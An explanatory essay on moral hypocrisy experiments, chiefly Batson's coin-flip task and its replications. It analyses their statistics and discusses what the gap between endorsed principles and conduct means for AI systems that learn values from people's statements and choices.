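# Moral hypocrisy experiments and the gap between endorsed principles and conduct

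## What moral hypocrisy means and why it is a problem for learning values

Moral hypocrisy, as social psychologists use the term, is the motive to appear moral, to other people or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral. Experiments on it go back to *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997), in which 80 female undergraduates divided a pleasant and a dull task between themselves and another participant. C. Daniel Batson, an American social psychologist known for his work on altruism, kept refining the set-up for years. Other psychologists have since built experiments in which people excuse in themselves what they condemn in others. The findings matter to philosophers, who disagree about what it takes to hold a principle, and to people who design AI systems that learn a person's values from what that person says and does.

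*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the experimental set-up at length. In a typical case, a student, call her Dana, has to assign one task to herself and another to a participant she will never meet. One task is easy and earns a raffle ticket with a chance at 30 dollars, while the other is tedious and earns nothing. The experimenter gives her a coin she can use if she wants, and mentions that earlier participants thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance and that the other participant will never know that anyone chose. Dana agrees that the coin should decide. She flips it alone behind a closed door and the other person wins, but she takes the raffle task anyway.

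Dana is invented, but some of Batson's participants did what she does. Her *endorsed principle*, the rule she says is right whether or not she follows it, is that both people should have an equal chance. Her *conduct*, what she does when the choice is real and she has something to lose, is to favour herself. It is therefore unclear which of the two shows what she values.

*Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (Batson and Thompson, 2001) distinguishes three motives that could lie behind such a scene. *Moral integrity* is the motive to uphold a moral principle for its own sake. *Moral hypocrisy* is the motive only to appear to uphold it. In *overpowered integrity*, a person sincerely intends to follow the principle but abandons it on seeing what they would lose by following it. Because these motives are defined by their goals, a single act seldom shows which one a person has. For example, if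 Dana had won the toss, she would have looked exactly like a person of integrity.

Batson's idea of integrity is also narrower than the everyday one. Carbonell explains in a review of Batson's 2016 book *What's Wrong with Morality?* that he does not count altruism as a moral motive. Someone who helps a frail man with his groceries because they care about him is acting from altruism, and would show integrity only if they helped him for the sake of a principle. A student who gave the raffle task away out of sympathy would therefore not show integrity in Batson's sense.

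People can appear moral to others or to themselves. *Impression management* is knowingly acting so as to look good to other people. *Self-deception* is handling evidence about one's own act so that one need not see it as wrong. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might deceive themselves. Dana could misperceive what she did, by glancing at the coin and persuading herself that it fell her way. Or she could see how it fell and avoid comparing her choice with the rule.

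### Two forms of hypocrisy

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes two ways researchers have measured hypocrisy. Some, including Batson, look for a mismatch between a person's principles and actions, as when she judges a choice wrong and makes it anyway. Others look for a *double standard*, which means judging the same act more leniently in oneself, or in one's group, than in others. The reverse pattern, judging oneself more harshly than others, is called *hypercrisy*.

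Yu and colleagues propose to put both forms on one scale, using a task in which people trade money for themselves against electric shocks to a stranger. Their model gives the more harmful option the value

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the chooser's aversion to harm. At κ = 0 only the money counts, and at κ = 1 only the shocks do. The probability of choosing the harmful option is 1/(1 + e^(−βV)), so it rises with V, and a larger β describes a person whose choices follow the values more strictly. At V = 0 the person is indifferent, which happens when the money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ).

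Suppose, for illustration, that a man's own choices fit κ = 0.3, so he will deliver a shock for anything above about 0.43 units of money. Suppose his verdicts on such choices fit κ = 0.7, so he thinks it wrong to accept less than about 2.33 units. The difference between those two prices measures the mismatch between his principle and his conduct. To measure a double standard, we would compare the price at which he excuses himself with the price at which he excuses someone else. This scheme is attractive because it treats hypocrisy as a matter of degree. Simply labelling people hypocrites would hide the fact that judgment and conduct can be related across a population even though many individuals fall short of their own judgments. In experiments that Yu and colleagues review, people who were more averse to hurting others in their own choices also gave harm more weight when they blamed other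 people.

A person can have either form without the other. *Is it good to feel bad about littering?* (Schwartz and Inbar, 2023) studied how observers see people who routinely do things they themselves may think wrong. A man might litter even though he believes littering is wrong, and think it just as bad when he does it as when his neighbour does. He would be violating his own principle without holding a double standard.

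Rossi (2021) imagines the opposite case in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*. Phil, a fan of the Philadelphia Eagles football team, wants rioters in a Black neighbourhood punished severely for destroying property, but when Eagles fans burn cars, he says they were blowing off steam. His two verdicts conflict with each other, even though he has burned nothing himself and so has not acted against a rule he endorses.

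Rossi considers this inconsistent because moral judgments are general. Whoever calls an act wrong for one person is committed to calling it wrong for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Without that principle, "these people are excused" and "those people are not" do not contradict each other on their face. Almost nobody disputes the principle, but applying it depends heavily on which circumstances count as relevantly similar. Phil can always reply that the cases differ, and sometimes a person who says so is right.

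The distinction also affects how one reads the experiments. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2012), in *Hypocrisy*, point out that a 2007 study by Valdesolo and DeSteno compared the fairness ratings of people who took the better task with those of separate observers. The difference was between groups, and no single participant had behaved inconsistently. More recent work often asks the same person to rate both their own conduct and other people's. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, call double standards "interpersonal" hypocrisy and saying one thing but doing another "intrapersonal" hypocrisy. They scored double standards as the difference between each student's ratings of their own misdeeds and of other people's. When they first tired participants with a demanding attention task, double standards increased significantly, while the mismatch between principle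 and act increased only marginally (p = 0.053). This is weak evidence that the two forms have different causes, because a result just short of significance does not show that there was no effect.

### What hypocrisy is not

Most people are occasionally inconsistent, and most of this inconsistency is not hypocrisy. The philosophers Isserow and Klein mention the person who praises a diet for weeks and then gives in to a chocolate cake. They suggest that failures like this differ from hypocrisy in kind, not just in degree.

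Small changes to Dana's story show the differences. If she intends to follow the coin toss, knows she is breaking her own rule as she takes the raffle task, and claims no credit for having flipped, she shows weakness of will. If she decides after the flip that a stranger who will never know about it isn't owed an equal chance, and would say so openly, she is acting on a new view. If she mixes up which side of the coin stood for whom, she breaks the rule without knowing it, and we can't tell from her act how much she cares about the rule.

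Lying is harder to separate from hypocrisy, because a hypocrite may well lie. Dana lies if she says she won a flip she knows she lost, or if she praised the coin only to please the experimenter. But she can also be a hypocrite while saying only true things, such as "I flipped the coin."

Hypocrisy must then require more than inconsistency, but there is no agreement on what. Batson says it is the person's motive. Rossi requires that the inconsistency express values the person holds or claims to hold, and that it manifest one of four vices, all of which involve representing oneself as better than one is. People ordinarily use the word more loosely than Batson or Rossi do. Alicke and colleagues gave short scenarios to 959 psychology students, and about 57% called a father hypocritical for forbidding his son the drugs he openly admitted to having used himself. When he lied about his past, 69%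 did. For a smoking teacher who tells his students not to smoke, the figure was 39% when he was open about his smoking and 90% when he lied. Deceit makes people more likely to call someone a hypocrite, but many do so without it, so we can infer little about a person's motives from the label.

### The value learner's problem

A *value learner* is a system that infers what a person values from the person's choices, statements or both, so that it can act on those values. People do something similar with one another. In studies that Yu and colleagues describe, participants watched two agents trade money against a stranger's pain and predicted each next choice. A model in which observers keep revising their estimate of the agent's κ, and revise it more when they are less sure of it, captured 87% of the variance in the laboratory participants' predictions. Those participants had only choices to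 go on, whereas Dana has also made a statement.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, discusses the machine version of this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The reward function represents numerically what the behaviour is meant to achieve. This method relies on *revealed preferences*, which are what a person's choices imply they want, given an assumption about how people choose. A *stated preference* is what the person reports wanting or approving. Choices are appealing as evidence because a system can observe them directly and in real time.

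Dana's statement and her conduct give conflicting evidence about what she values. Let t be the value she places on the raffle task and f the value she places on abiding by the toss. If her statement that the coin should decide reports her priorities, f is larger than t, but if her conduct reveals them, t is larger than f. Since no values of t and f fit both, the learner has to discount the statement, treat the act as a mistake, or suppose that something is involved that neither number describes.

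A learner that relies on conduct alone still can't be sure what someone values. Gabriel cites a result from the computer scientists Ng and Russell that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. Taking the raffle task is optimal for someone indifferent to fairness, but also for someone who values abiding by the coin toss only slightly less than the raffle task. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs an assumption about how rational Dana is, and that assumption is controversial. Watching her make the same choice a hundred times would not help much, but it might help to watch her when being fair means giving up more or less, or when somebody can see the coin. The psychologists' experiments are useful here because they vary such conditions.

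Another difficulty would remain even with better inference. Gabriel argues that we cannot work out what ought to be done from what people do or already believe, since they could be mistaken in either. A learner might infer exactly what Dana wants and still not know whether to help her get it.

### Three readings of Dana

One reading is that **the principle is for show**. Dana wants the raffle task and also wants to have been fair, or at least to feel that she was. Flipping a coin she can ignore gives her both. On this reading, her statement is evidence of what she thinks other people admire or what she would like to believe about herself. A system that served her actual wants would get her the better task and an easy conscience. If this reading is right, we would expect her to follow the toss once she can't fudge it without noticing.

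Alternatively, **the principle is sincere but outweighed**. She does care about giving the stranger an equal chance, but she cares about the raffle more. In overpowered integrity, she sets out in good faith and finds this out too late. If her principle is outweighed, she should keep to the toss when the alternative is less tedious. A learner that dismissed her principle after one failure, when she had a lot to lose, would be wrong about all the cases where she had less to lose and would have honoured it.

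Sie defends a version of the remaining possibility, that **the person never held the principle in the form stated**. Sie argues that in everyday life people feel bound to offer an equal chance when someone else is visibly in the same position, but not to share every piece of luck with whoever turns up later. Dana got to the choice first. On this account, she may have understood the question about fairness as asking what would be exemplary, and answered accordingly. Carbonell raises a related doubt, that students may treat such tasks as games they are supposed to play to win. In that case, a learner that took Dana's sentence as a strict rule would be holding her to something she never accepted. However, many participants who take the better task later rate their own choice as not very moral, which counts against this reading. Sie replies that people will say they could have done better morally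 without believing that they broke an obligation.

The readings can also be true of different people in the same experiment. If eighteen of twenty students take the raffle task, some may never have cared about the coin while others gave it up with regret, and the total doesn't show how many belong to each group.

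## The coin-flip experiments

The coin flip in Batson's experiments helps distinguish people who openly take the better task from those who win it in a fair toss and those who ignore a toss that went against them. Batson et al. ran three small studies, the first without a coin.

Each student faced Dana's choice between the raffle task and the dull one. According to Sie, the experimenter told the student that the research was about the relation between reward and performance, and that dividing the tasks served a second purpose of the study. Afterwards the student said what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been and rated how she had assigned them from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right). The other participant did not exist, so the experimenters could have every student make the choice.

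In Study 1 the experimenter did not mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 students gave themselves the raffle task, though only one student later called that the most moral thing to do. Sie reports average self-ratings of 4.4 for people who took the better task and 8.4 for those who gave it away. Taking the better task was selfish but not obviously hypocritical, because the students had not pretended to be fair before choosing and rated themselves lower when asked.

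Study 2, with another 20 students, added the sentence about an equal chance being fairest to the instructions and supplied the optional coin in a sealed plastic wrapper. Students who wanted to give both people an equal chance could flip the coin and accept a 50% risk of doing the dull task. But nobody else would see how it landed, so the coin was equally useful to someone who only wanted to be able to say they had flipped it.

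Ten students flipped the coin and ten did not, and nine in each group took the raffle task. If all ten flippers had followed the coin, about five of them would have done the dull task. In total, 18 of the 20 students took the raffle task, two more than in Study 1, so the coin and the sentence about fairness did not help the other participant.

The remaining 40 students took part in Study 3, where the suggested moral strategy was to accept an assignment made by the experimenter. They were significantly more likely to accept it when it gave them the raffle task. A student could see which task she would get before deciding whether to accept the assignment, so she could favor herself without misreporting a coin flip.

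### How many people overrode the coin

A fair coin would rarely produce the result of Study 2. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. One has ten wins and ten have nine, so the probability of nine or more wins is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. Unless the students were very lucky, some of them lost and took the raffle task anyway.

To estimate how many, suppose that everyone who wins takes the raffle task, and that a share h of those who lose override the coin and take it as well. The share of flippers we should expect to end up with the raffle task is then

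0.5 + 0.5h

Setting this equal to the observed 0.9 gives h = 0.8. We would expect five of the ten flippers to lose, so the estimate implies that four of those five overrode the coin and one kept to it. Nine other students took the better task without flipping. Open selfishness was therefore about twice as common in Study 2 as cheating on a toss.

Ten people are too few to precisely estimate h, the share of losers who override the coin. A 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 0.56 to just under 1, which puts h anywhere between about 0.11 and nearly 1. If only half of losers overrode the coin, each flipper would have a 75% chance of ending up with the raffle task, and nine or more out of ten would do so in about 24% of experiments this size. Study 2 is still good evidence that some people overrode the coin.

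### Watching the toss

The students' ratings of themselves are harder to interpret. Those who took the raffle task after flipping rated their way of assigning the tasks 7.11 on average, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs 3.56. People may be able to flip a coin, ignore the result, and still feel that they acted rather well, or the flippers' average may be higher only because some of them had honestly won the raffle task and were entitled to rate themselves highly.

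Honest winners could just about account for the whole difference. Suppose that the students who overrode the coin thought no better of themselves than those who never flipped. If five of the nine had won honestly and four had overridden the coin, the honest winners would have had to average almost 10 on a scale that stops at 9. If six had won honestly, they would have needed an average of only 8.9, and six or more wins in ten tosses happen about 38% of the time.

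In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (2002), Batson and colleagues tested this by finding out who had really won. They put coloured labels on the coin. According to Sie, an observer could tell the colours apart through a tiny opening in the paper covering a small window to the room. The experimenters could then sort the participants by what they had done:

| What the person did | Number of people | Average self-rating (1–9) |
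|---|---|---|
| Gave the other participant the better task | 8 | 8.50 |
| Won the toss and took the better task | 11 | 7.45 |
| Claimed a toss but fudged the result, and took the better task | 16 | 5.56 |
| Took the better task without flipping | 9 | 3.89 |

Honest winners did inflate the flippers' average. Pooling the 11 winners with the 16 fudgers, as Batson et al. had to do in 1997, gives an average of 6.33. Excluding the winners lowers it to 5.56, which is still 1.67 points above the average for people who never flipped. Roughly two thirds of the gap therefore remains, so Batson et al. were right to say that honest winners do not explain it.

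The fudgers' average rating of 5.56 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, so they didn't see themselves as especially fair. But they rated their conduct higher than the people who never flipped did, even though both groups had left the other participant with the dull task and the fudgers had also faked a fair procedure. The higher rating doesn't prove that flipping made them feel better, because participants chose whether to flip. People who choose to flip may judge themselves more generously anyway. Testing this would require an experimenter to decide at random who flips.

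The hidden-observer results also allow a check on h. Even if all eight people who gave away the better task had first lost an honest toss, 16 of 24 losers, or 67%, would have overridden the coin. If some of the eight never flipped, the rate was higher. The 1997 estimate of 80% is therefore about right for participants in Batson's laboratory. The check is rough because fudgers could include people who never tossed the coin honestly, whereas h describes only people who lost.

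Batson and colleagues also considered whether people falsified the toss because social standards weren't salient enough when they chose, but the first of their two studies in 2002 did not support this. Labeling the coin clearly, so that nobody could mix up which side stood for whom, did not change the results either.

Telling students that the other participant would learn how the tasks had been assigned led many more of them to flip the coin. Sie gives the figure as 80% and Batson himself gives 90%, compared with half in the original version. But by Sie's account, the division of the tasks stayed the same. We would expect this if students flipped partly for an audience, since the other participant would hear that there had been a toss but couldn't see how it fell.

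### People who describe themselves as responsible

To test whether people who override the coin simply care little about morality, Batson's team compared what participants did with their scores on questionnaires about personal moral responsibility. People with high scores were more likely to flip the coin, but no more likely to abide by the result once they had flipped it.

Luck could have hidden a real difference here. If a scrupulous student and an unscrupulous one both win the toss, both take the raffle task, and we learn nothing about how either would have handled a loss. About half of all flippers win, so about half of the observations cannot show any link between responsibility and honesty. Batson and colleagues used the coloured labels to account for honest winners and found no evidence that these winners were why the scores failed to predict moral action.

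This negative result is fairly weak, however, because the study had only 16 people who fudged the toss and at most eight who accepted a losing one. A moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed in a group that small. The finding that responsible people flip more often is still useful, because it means that people can choose a fair procedure without accepting its outcome. If we saw only who flipped the coin, we would think the high scorers were fairer than the others.

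### Independent repetitions

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) ran the largest replication, reported in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*. Their three online studies included a total of 1,151 American participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each participant assigned one of two arithmetic tasks to themselves and the other to an anonymous partner. One task took 5 minutes and the other 20, so participants stood to gain 15 minutes instead of a raffle ticket. They could take the short task, take the long one, or flip their own coin and report the result.

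In the first study, 101 of 218 people chose the coin, and 69 of those 101 took the short task. In the third study, which Dong and colleagues preregistered (they filed their plan publicly before running it), 242 of 607 people chose the coin, and 168 of them took the short task. The formula above gives h = 0.37 for the first study and 0.39 for the third. Combining the two studies gives h = 0.38, with a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.48.

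The basic finding holds up in much larger samples, but participants override the coin about half as often as Batson et al.'s figures imply. Chance could explain the difference from the 1997 study. If Dong and colleagues' rate were the true one, at least nine of ten flippers would still take the better task about 13% of the time. The difference from the 2002 study is harder to explain by chance, because at least two thirds of the losers there overrode the coin. The experiments also differ in the prize, the participants and the setting, any of which might matter. Less privacy online can't be the explanation, since nobody was near the online participants when they flipped.

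In these larger samples, too, only a small share of all participants overrode a coin. In the third study, 321 of 607 people (53%) openly took the short task. Another 242 used a coin, and 168 of them took the short task. We would expect only 121 to win the flip, so about 47 of the 168, or 8% of all participants, had probably lost. The other 74 coin users accepted the long task, although nobody could have checked their report, and 44 people chose the long task outright.

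Batson et al. took their results as evidence of moral hypocrisy. Some of the people who overrode their coins in the online studies may well have had that motive. But more than twice as many spent an extra 15 minutes on arithmetic when they could have avoided it, and the theory has to allow for them too. They may have been upholding a principle for its own sake, or wanted to go on thinking of themselves as honest. We can't tell which from the experiment, but either way the principle they endorsed affected what they did.

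In their second study, Dong and colleagues replaced the coin with a computerized randomizer that always assigned the long task, so they didn't have to estimate how many people had lost. Of 233 people, 205 (88%) started the short task anyway. Oddly, people overrode the result most often in the study where they had most reason to think an experimenter could see them do it. Dong and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unsure about the randomization because the computer only showed them a result. People who suspect that a draw is rigged, as this one was, may feel free to ignore it, so 88% probably overestimates how often people override a draw they believe is fair.

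In their third study, Dong and colleagues also tried to change how moral people felt by giving them a personality test with made-up results. Some were told that they had scored higher on morality than 87% to 93% of earlier participants, and the rest were told that they were about average. In the first group, 51.2% then used the coin or took the long task, compared with 43.1% in the second. Among those who flipped, the two groups were equally likely to report a result in their own favour. As in Batson's experiments, getting more people to choose a fair procedure did not make them use it more honestly.

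Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern for moral identity, which is how important traits such as fairness, honesty and kindness are to a person's self-image. In the third study, people with a stronger moral identity were less likely to take the short task openly, but no less likely to take it after a flip. The researchers conclude that moral identity motivates people to appear moral in public but not to act with integrity in private.

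Their evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the third study, each extra point on a seven-point scale of moral identity multiplied by 1.12 the odds that a flipper took the long task. The 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.64, so a fairly substantial effect remains possible. In the study with the computerized randomizer, where the experimenters knew who had cheated, each point multiplied the odds of honesty by 1.53, which lies inside that interval. Dong and colleagues think that people with a strong moral identity behaved better there because the computer could trace them. But moral identity may make people somewhat more honest everywhere, and the coin studies may have missed this because they could not separate honest winners from people who overrode a loss.

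Other researchers have found the effect with different stakes and in different places. *Moral Hypocrisy, Of Proud and Grateful People*, an article quoted in *How do pride and gratitude affect hypocrisy?*, describes an experiment with an Asian sample. Participants in a neutral mood showed about as much hypocrisy as those in earlier American studies. Those induced to feel proud showed a similar amount, while those induced to feel grateful showed little. If mood matters that much, a single trial is a poor predictor of what someone would do on another day.

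*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies in which 256 participants played a dictator game, where one person decides how to split money with another. They were willing to let a coin determine the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they saw in advance the advantage of being able to ignore it. This goes further than Batson's Study 2 of 1997, which doesn't show whether the flippers would have used a coin they had to obey. Some of them may have meant to be fair until they lost.

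In *Hypocrites or maligned cooperative participants?* (2010), Fernandez Dols, Aguilar and colleagues, the most critical of the independent teams, traced the hypocrisy to the experimenter's instructions. They argued that Batson's procedure placed two contradictory demands on students. The experimenter invited them to look after themselves in private, which they could reasonably regard as justified when only one person could have the better task, and then asked them to pay public lip service to a rule that went beyond what duty required. A cooperative student would do both and look like a hypocrite. When the team removed either demand, the hypocrisy no longer occurred.

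The online studies answer only part of this criticism. Dong and colleagues describe offering the coin as one of three options, without saying what earlier participants thought fairest, and nearly four in ten participants who lost the flip still overrode it. Evidently, people will cheat on a coin flip without first being told that it is the fairest method. But Dong and colleagues did not measure how moral participants later said their actions were. Fernandez Dols and colleagues blame the instructions for the mismatch between private acts and public ratings, and a larger sample of coin flips cannot show whether they are right.

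## How people cheat the coin and still feel fair

In the 2002 study, people who fudged the coin toss rated their conduct higher than people who openly took the raffle task. Psychologists disagree about how the fudgers managed this. They may have deceived themselves, knowingly flipped the coin to look good, or flipped in good faith and looked for an excuse only after losing. The answer bears on whether Dana was sincere when she agreed that the coin should decide.

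### Misreading the coin

In 1999, Batson and colleagues considered two kinds of self-deception. In the simpler one, Dana misperceives what she did. This is easy with an ordinary coin, because if she never settles which side stands for whom, she can watch it land heads and only then decide that heads stood for her.

Batson and colleagues therefore labelled the coin in their first study to show who would get which task. If people had been cheating by misreading the coin, the share of flippers who took the better task should have fallen towards half. Instead, 86% took it. By the formula in the previous section, about 72% of those who lost the flip must have overridden the result, so people evidently don't need to confuse the two sides to cheat.

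The labels don't prevent other misperceptions. Dana could call a losing toss a practice throw, or decide that it didn't count because the coin hit the desk. Someone who allows herself up to three tosses and stops at the first win will get the better task 87.5% of the time. A group of people who did this would produce almost the same figure as the labelled coin did, and the winners could truthfully say that the coin had come up in their favour.

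### Facing a mirror

The other kind of self-deception is to avoid comparing one's conduct with one's standard. Batson and colleagues used a mirror to force the comparison, drawing on an older idea in psychology that people who see themselves become more aware of any gap between what they do and what they think is right. Among participants who flipped the coin, 85% took the better task when the mirror was turned away from them, compared with 50% when they faced it, which is the rate expected if they had followed the coin honestly.

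A figure of 85% can come from a group as small as 13, if 11 people take the better task. If 11 of 13 coin flippers took it without the mirror and 5 of 10 took it with the mirror, Fisher's exact test, a method for comparing small groups, gives p = 0.17, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 17 of 20 and 10 of 20, the percentages are the same but p = 0.04, which would be moderate evidence of a difference.

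Batson's other experiments somewhat strengthen the evidence that a mirror reduces cheating, since 85% to 90% of flippers took the better task in those as well. If the true rate without a mirror is 85%, five or fewer out of ten flippers would take the better task only about 1% of the time. But ten people are too few to show that the mirror makes everybody honest. The 95% confidence interval for the mirror group's five out of ten runs from 19% to 81%, and at the upper end more than 60% of those who lost the flip would still be overriding the coin. The mirror may also have changed who chose to flip. If it discouraged people who planned to cheat from flipping, the remaining flippers would look more honest even if nobody had become more honest.

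Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, offers a different explanation of the mirror. Our ancestors rarely saw their own reflections, he argues, so a face in a mirror may register as another person watching. He models the decision to cheat as a gamble with the expected utility

EU = b(1 − p) + cp

where b is the benefit of getting away with it, p is the perceived chance of getting caught, and c is the (negative) value of getting caught. Not cheating has a utility of 0. If the raffle task is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −4, cheating pays whenever p is below 0.2. A mirror that makes people feel watched would raise p and could tip them into honesty without making them think about fairness at all.

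Defever tested this by giving Batson's task to 161 students and using mirrors to create three levels of apparent observation. He predicted that students who felt more watched would flip more often and use the coin more honestly, but he found no effect on behaviour. This counts against his explanation. It also counts against Batson's, because a mirror should have made these students compare their conduct with their standards whether or not they felt watched. If about half the students flipped, as in Batson's original study, each condition had about 27 flippers, which would usually be enough to reveal a drop from 85% to 50%. Defever's experiment is a single master's thesis and not an exact repetition, but its groups may have been larger than those behind Batson's percentages.

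There is another reason to doubt that the mirror works by making people feel watched. When Batson's participants expected the other person to hear how they had assigned the tasks, more of them flipped the coin, but the division of the tasks stayed the same. The mirror, however, seemed to make participants flip honestly. An imagined watcher in the room might still affect people differently from a stranger who hears about the toss later, because only the watcher could see how the coin fell.

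In their third study, Batson and colleagues did not draw participants' attention to any moral standard before they acted. Seeing themselves in the mirror now had the opposite effect, as participants acted less morally and brought their standards closer to their conduct. People can close the gap between principle and conduct by changing either one, and the principle may be easier to change when nobody has just stated it. For example, Dana could take the raffle task in front of the mirror and then, when the experimenter asks, say that whoever chooses first is morally free to choose.

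An experimenter who looked only for a mismatch between principle and conduct would call Dana consistent in that case. Any principle that people report after acting may therefore be influenced by what they have just done. People seem to adjust their standards to fit their conduct less when there is no mirror. In Batson's first experiment, which also did not mention morality, hardly anyone who took the better task said that doing so was the most moral choice.

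Sie argues that people in these experiments may deceive themselves about their motives because they care so much about morality. On that reading, Dana avoids comparing her act with the rule because the comparison would hurt, and it would hurt only if the rule mattered to her.

### Flipping in the hope of winning

Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, question whether people intend to cheat when they pick up the coin. They propose that people revise their moral preferences as their options change. Before the toss, Dana could still win the raffle task honestly and keep a clear conscience, so she flips the coin hoping for both. She starts to rationalize taking the raffle task anyway only after she loses and can no longer have both.

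Suppose, with invented numbers, that the raffle task is worth 10 to Dana, the dull task is worth 0, and taking the raffle task openly would cause her 12 points of self-reproach. Taking it openly is then worth −2. Flipping the coin and obeying it is worth 5 on average, so she flips, and she means to obey. Now suppose she loses. Obeying the coin no longer offers her a chance at the raffle task, so it is worth 0. If she can persuade herself that she did give the other person a chance, and that a stranger won't mind a little dull work, her self-reproach might fall from 12 to 6. Overriding the coin is then worth 4, so she overrides it, even though she has learned nothing new about fairness since the toss.

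Someone else might feel only 3 points of self-reproach for taking the raffle task openly, and only 1 if she could say she had flipped. Taking the task openly is worth 7 to her, more than the average of 5 she would get from obeying the toss. A toss she can override is worth 10 if she wins and 9 if she loses, so she prefers it to every other option. She is the hypocrite Batson describes. From outside, she and Dana look identical because both flip, lose and take the raffle task.

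Dana and the hypocrite would act differently if they had to obey the coin. Dana should still want to flip it, since she was going to obey it anyway. The hypocrite should decline to flip and openly take the raffle task. This prediction separates the two accounts most clearly, but refusing a binding coin is stronger evidence of hypocrisy than accepting one is of good faith. Refusal is hard to reconcile with good faith, but a hypocrite with a more sensitive conscience might accept a binding coin as the next best option.

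The accounts also disagree about when people make their excuses. If Batson is right, part of the coin's appeal is that people have an excuse ready before it lands. Lin and Miller expect people to make excuses only after losing the flip. They interpret the first two of their four studies as showing that people flip in the hope of serving themselves without self-reproach, and the last two as showing that people rationalize only once they can no longer win honestly.

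Lin and Miller's account resembles overpowered integrity, since in both cases Dana at first intends to obey the coin. But in overpowered integrity she flips because she wants to be fair, while in Lin and Miller's account she flips because she wants the better task and would like to get it fairly. She wouldn't have flipped if she could have taken that task with a clear conscience without the coin.

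### Cheating knowingly

In Germany, Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2012) investigated whether coin flippers sincerely intend, at the start, to obey the coin. Their paper, *Personal values and moral motivation*, uses a stricter definition of hypocrisy than Batson's, taken from the psychologists Monin and Merritt, in which a hypocrite makes a dishonest claim to virtue. Someone who honestly intends to obey the coin and then weakens has failed morally but is not a hypocrite.

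Their first study had 128 participants at the University of Cologne, half of whom were dictators. Each dictator sat alone at a computer with 10 euros to divide. They could keep 8 and give 2, split the money equally, or flip a coin with "8/2" on one side and "5/5" on the other. Of the 64 dictators, 26 flipped the coin, and all of them kept 8 euros. The chance of 26 fair tosses all landing on "8/2" is about one in 67 million. Even allowing for the small sample, at least 73% of those who lost the toss must have overridden the coin, compared with about 38% in the online coin studies by Dong and colleagues.

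The third study offered a coin that nobody could rig, and only 4 of 32 dictators chose it. If the flippers in the first study had been acting in good faith, about 13 would have chosen it. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred. The published article, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, concludes that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. For the Cologne dictators, the result is strong evidence against the idea that most flippers intended to obey the coin.

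It is less clear that the same is true of Batson's students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes Batson's task as a twist on the dictator game. His students could not divide a single raffle task, so a coin was the fairest method available, whereas the dictators could split the money. A dictator who wanted a clear conscience could be certain of one by choosing 5/5, while winning 8 euros on an honest toss would still leave the other person with 2. A binding coin was therefore a poor way for dictators to get what Lin and Miller think flippers want. Offering one in Batson's task would be a better test of their theory.

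The conclusion about self-deception also goes further than the evidence. The labels made the coin hard to misread, but people can deceive themselves without misreading it if they avoid comparing what they did with their moral standard. A dictator could see "5/5", take the 8 euros, and avoid thinking about the two together. Lönnqvist and colleagues found that participants tended to rate the morality of the different choices in self-serving ways, and that these ratings also depended on how the choice turned out. Such ratings would be strange if people cared only about how they looked to others, unless they were also trying to impress the researchers.

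Lönnqvist and colleagues draw further support from a questionnaire on personal values. People who score high on Conformity want to meet social expectations and avoid upsetting others, while those who score high on Universalism value equality and justice for everyone. Dictators who used the coin to hide their selfishness tended to score high on Conformity, and Universalism predicted fair behaviour. In the second study, which had no coin, some participants divided real money and others only said how they would divide it. The hypothetical divisions were fairer, and the discrepancy was again associated with Conformity.

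These correlations are consistent with people following moral norms mainly to satisfy others. But the evidence is indirect, because people who want to meet expectations may also deceive themselves. A conformist might feel uncomfortable about breaking a norm even in private, and so have more reason than most to avoid looking closely at what they did.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?*, used a task that leaves less doubt about what people know. A proposer divides a sum with a recipient who cannot refuse and does not know how large the sum is. With 14 units to share, the proposer can report a total of 8 and offer 4. The recipient sees an equal split, and the proposer keeps 10. A false total is hard to enter by mistake, so proposers who do this are faking fairness deliberately.

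Tang and colleagues also measured whether participants generally cared about other people's outcomes or mainly about their own. In the first experiment, with 147 students in Beijing, the more selfish participants lied more often when the recipient would never learn the true total than when the recipient would find out (p = 0.002). Prosocial participants lied less and showed no such difference (p = 0.73). An online experiment with 445 people added a reviewer who would rank the proposers' offers. Selfish participants faked fairness less when the reviewer would know the real total, and more when the reviewer would see only the false one.

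We would expect this behavior from people who were managing impressions. It shows that some people will lie to look fair, depending on who can find out. Cheating is easier in the coin task because Dana can do it without saying anything false to anyone. Some people who would never invent a number might still ignore the result of a coin flip if they could avoid thinking of it as a lie.

A longer version of the Cologne project, by Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch (2013), adds a fourth study in which making people aware of how common hypocrisy was in their situation made them less hypocritical. This result does not settle whether people use the coin to look fair to others or to deceive themselves. Those trying to impress others might give up the coin on realizing that it no longer fools anyone, but those deceiving themselves might also find it harder to feel fair about a trick they had just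 heard described.

### Feeling morally superior

Choosing the coin could help people both look good and feel good about themselves. Dong and colleagues emphasize the second motive, suggesting that people choose the coin partly to maintain a flattering view of themselves. They expected that making people feel morally superior would strengthen this motive.

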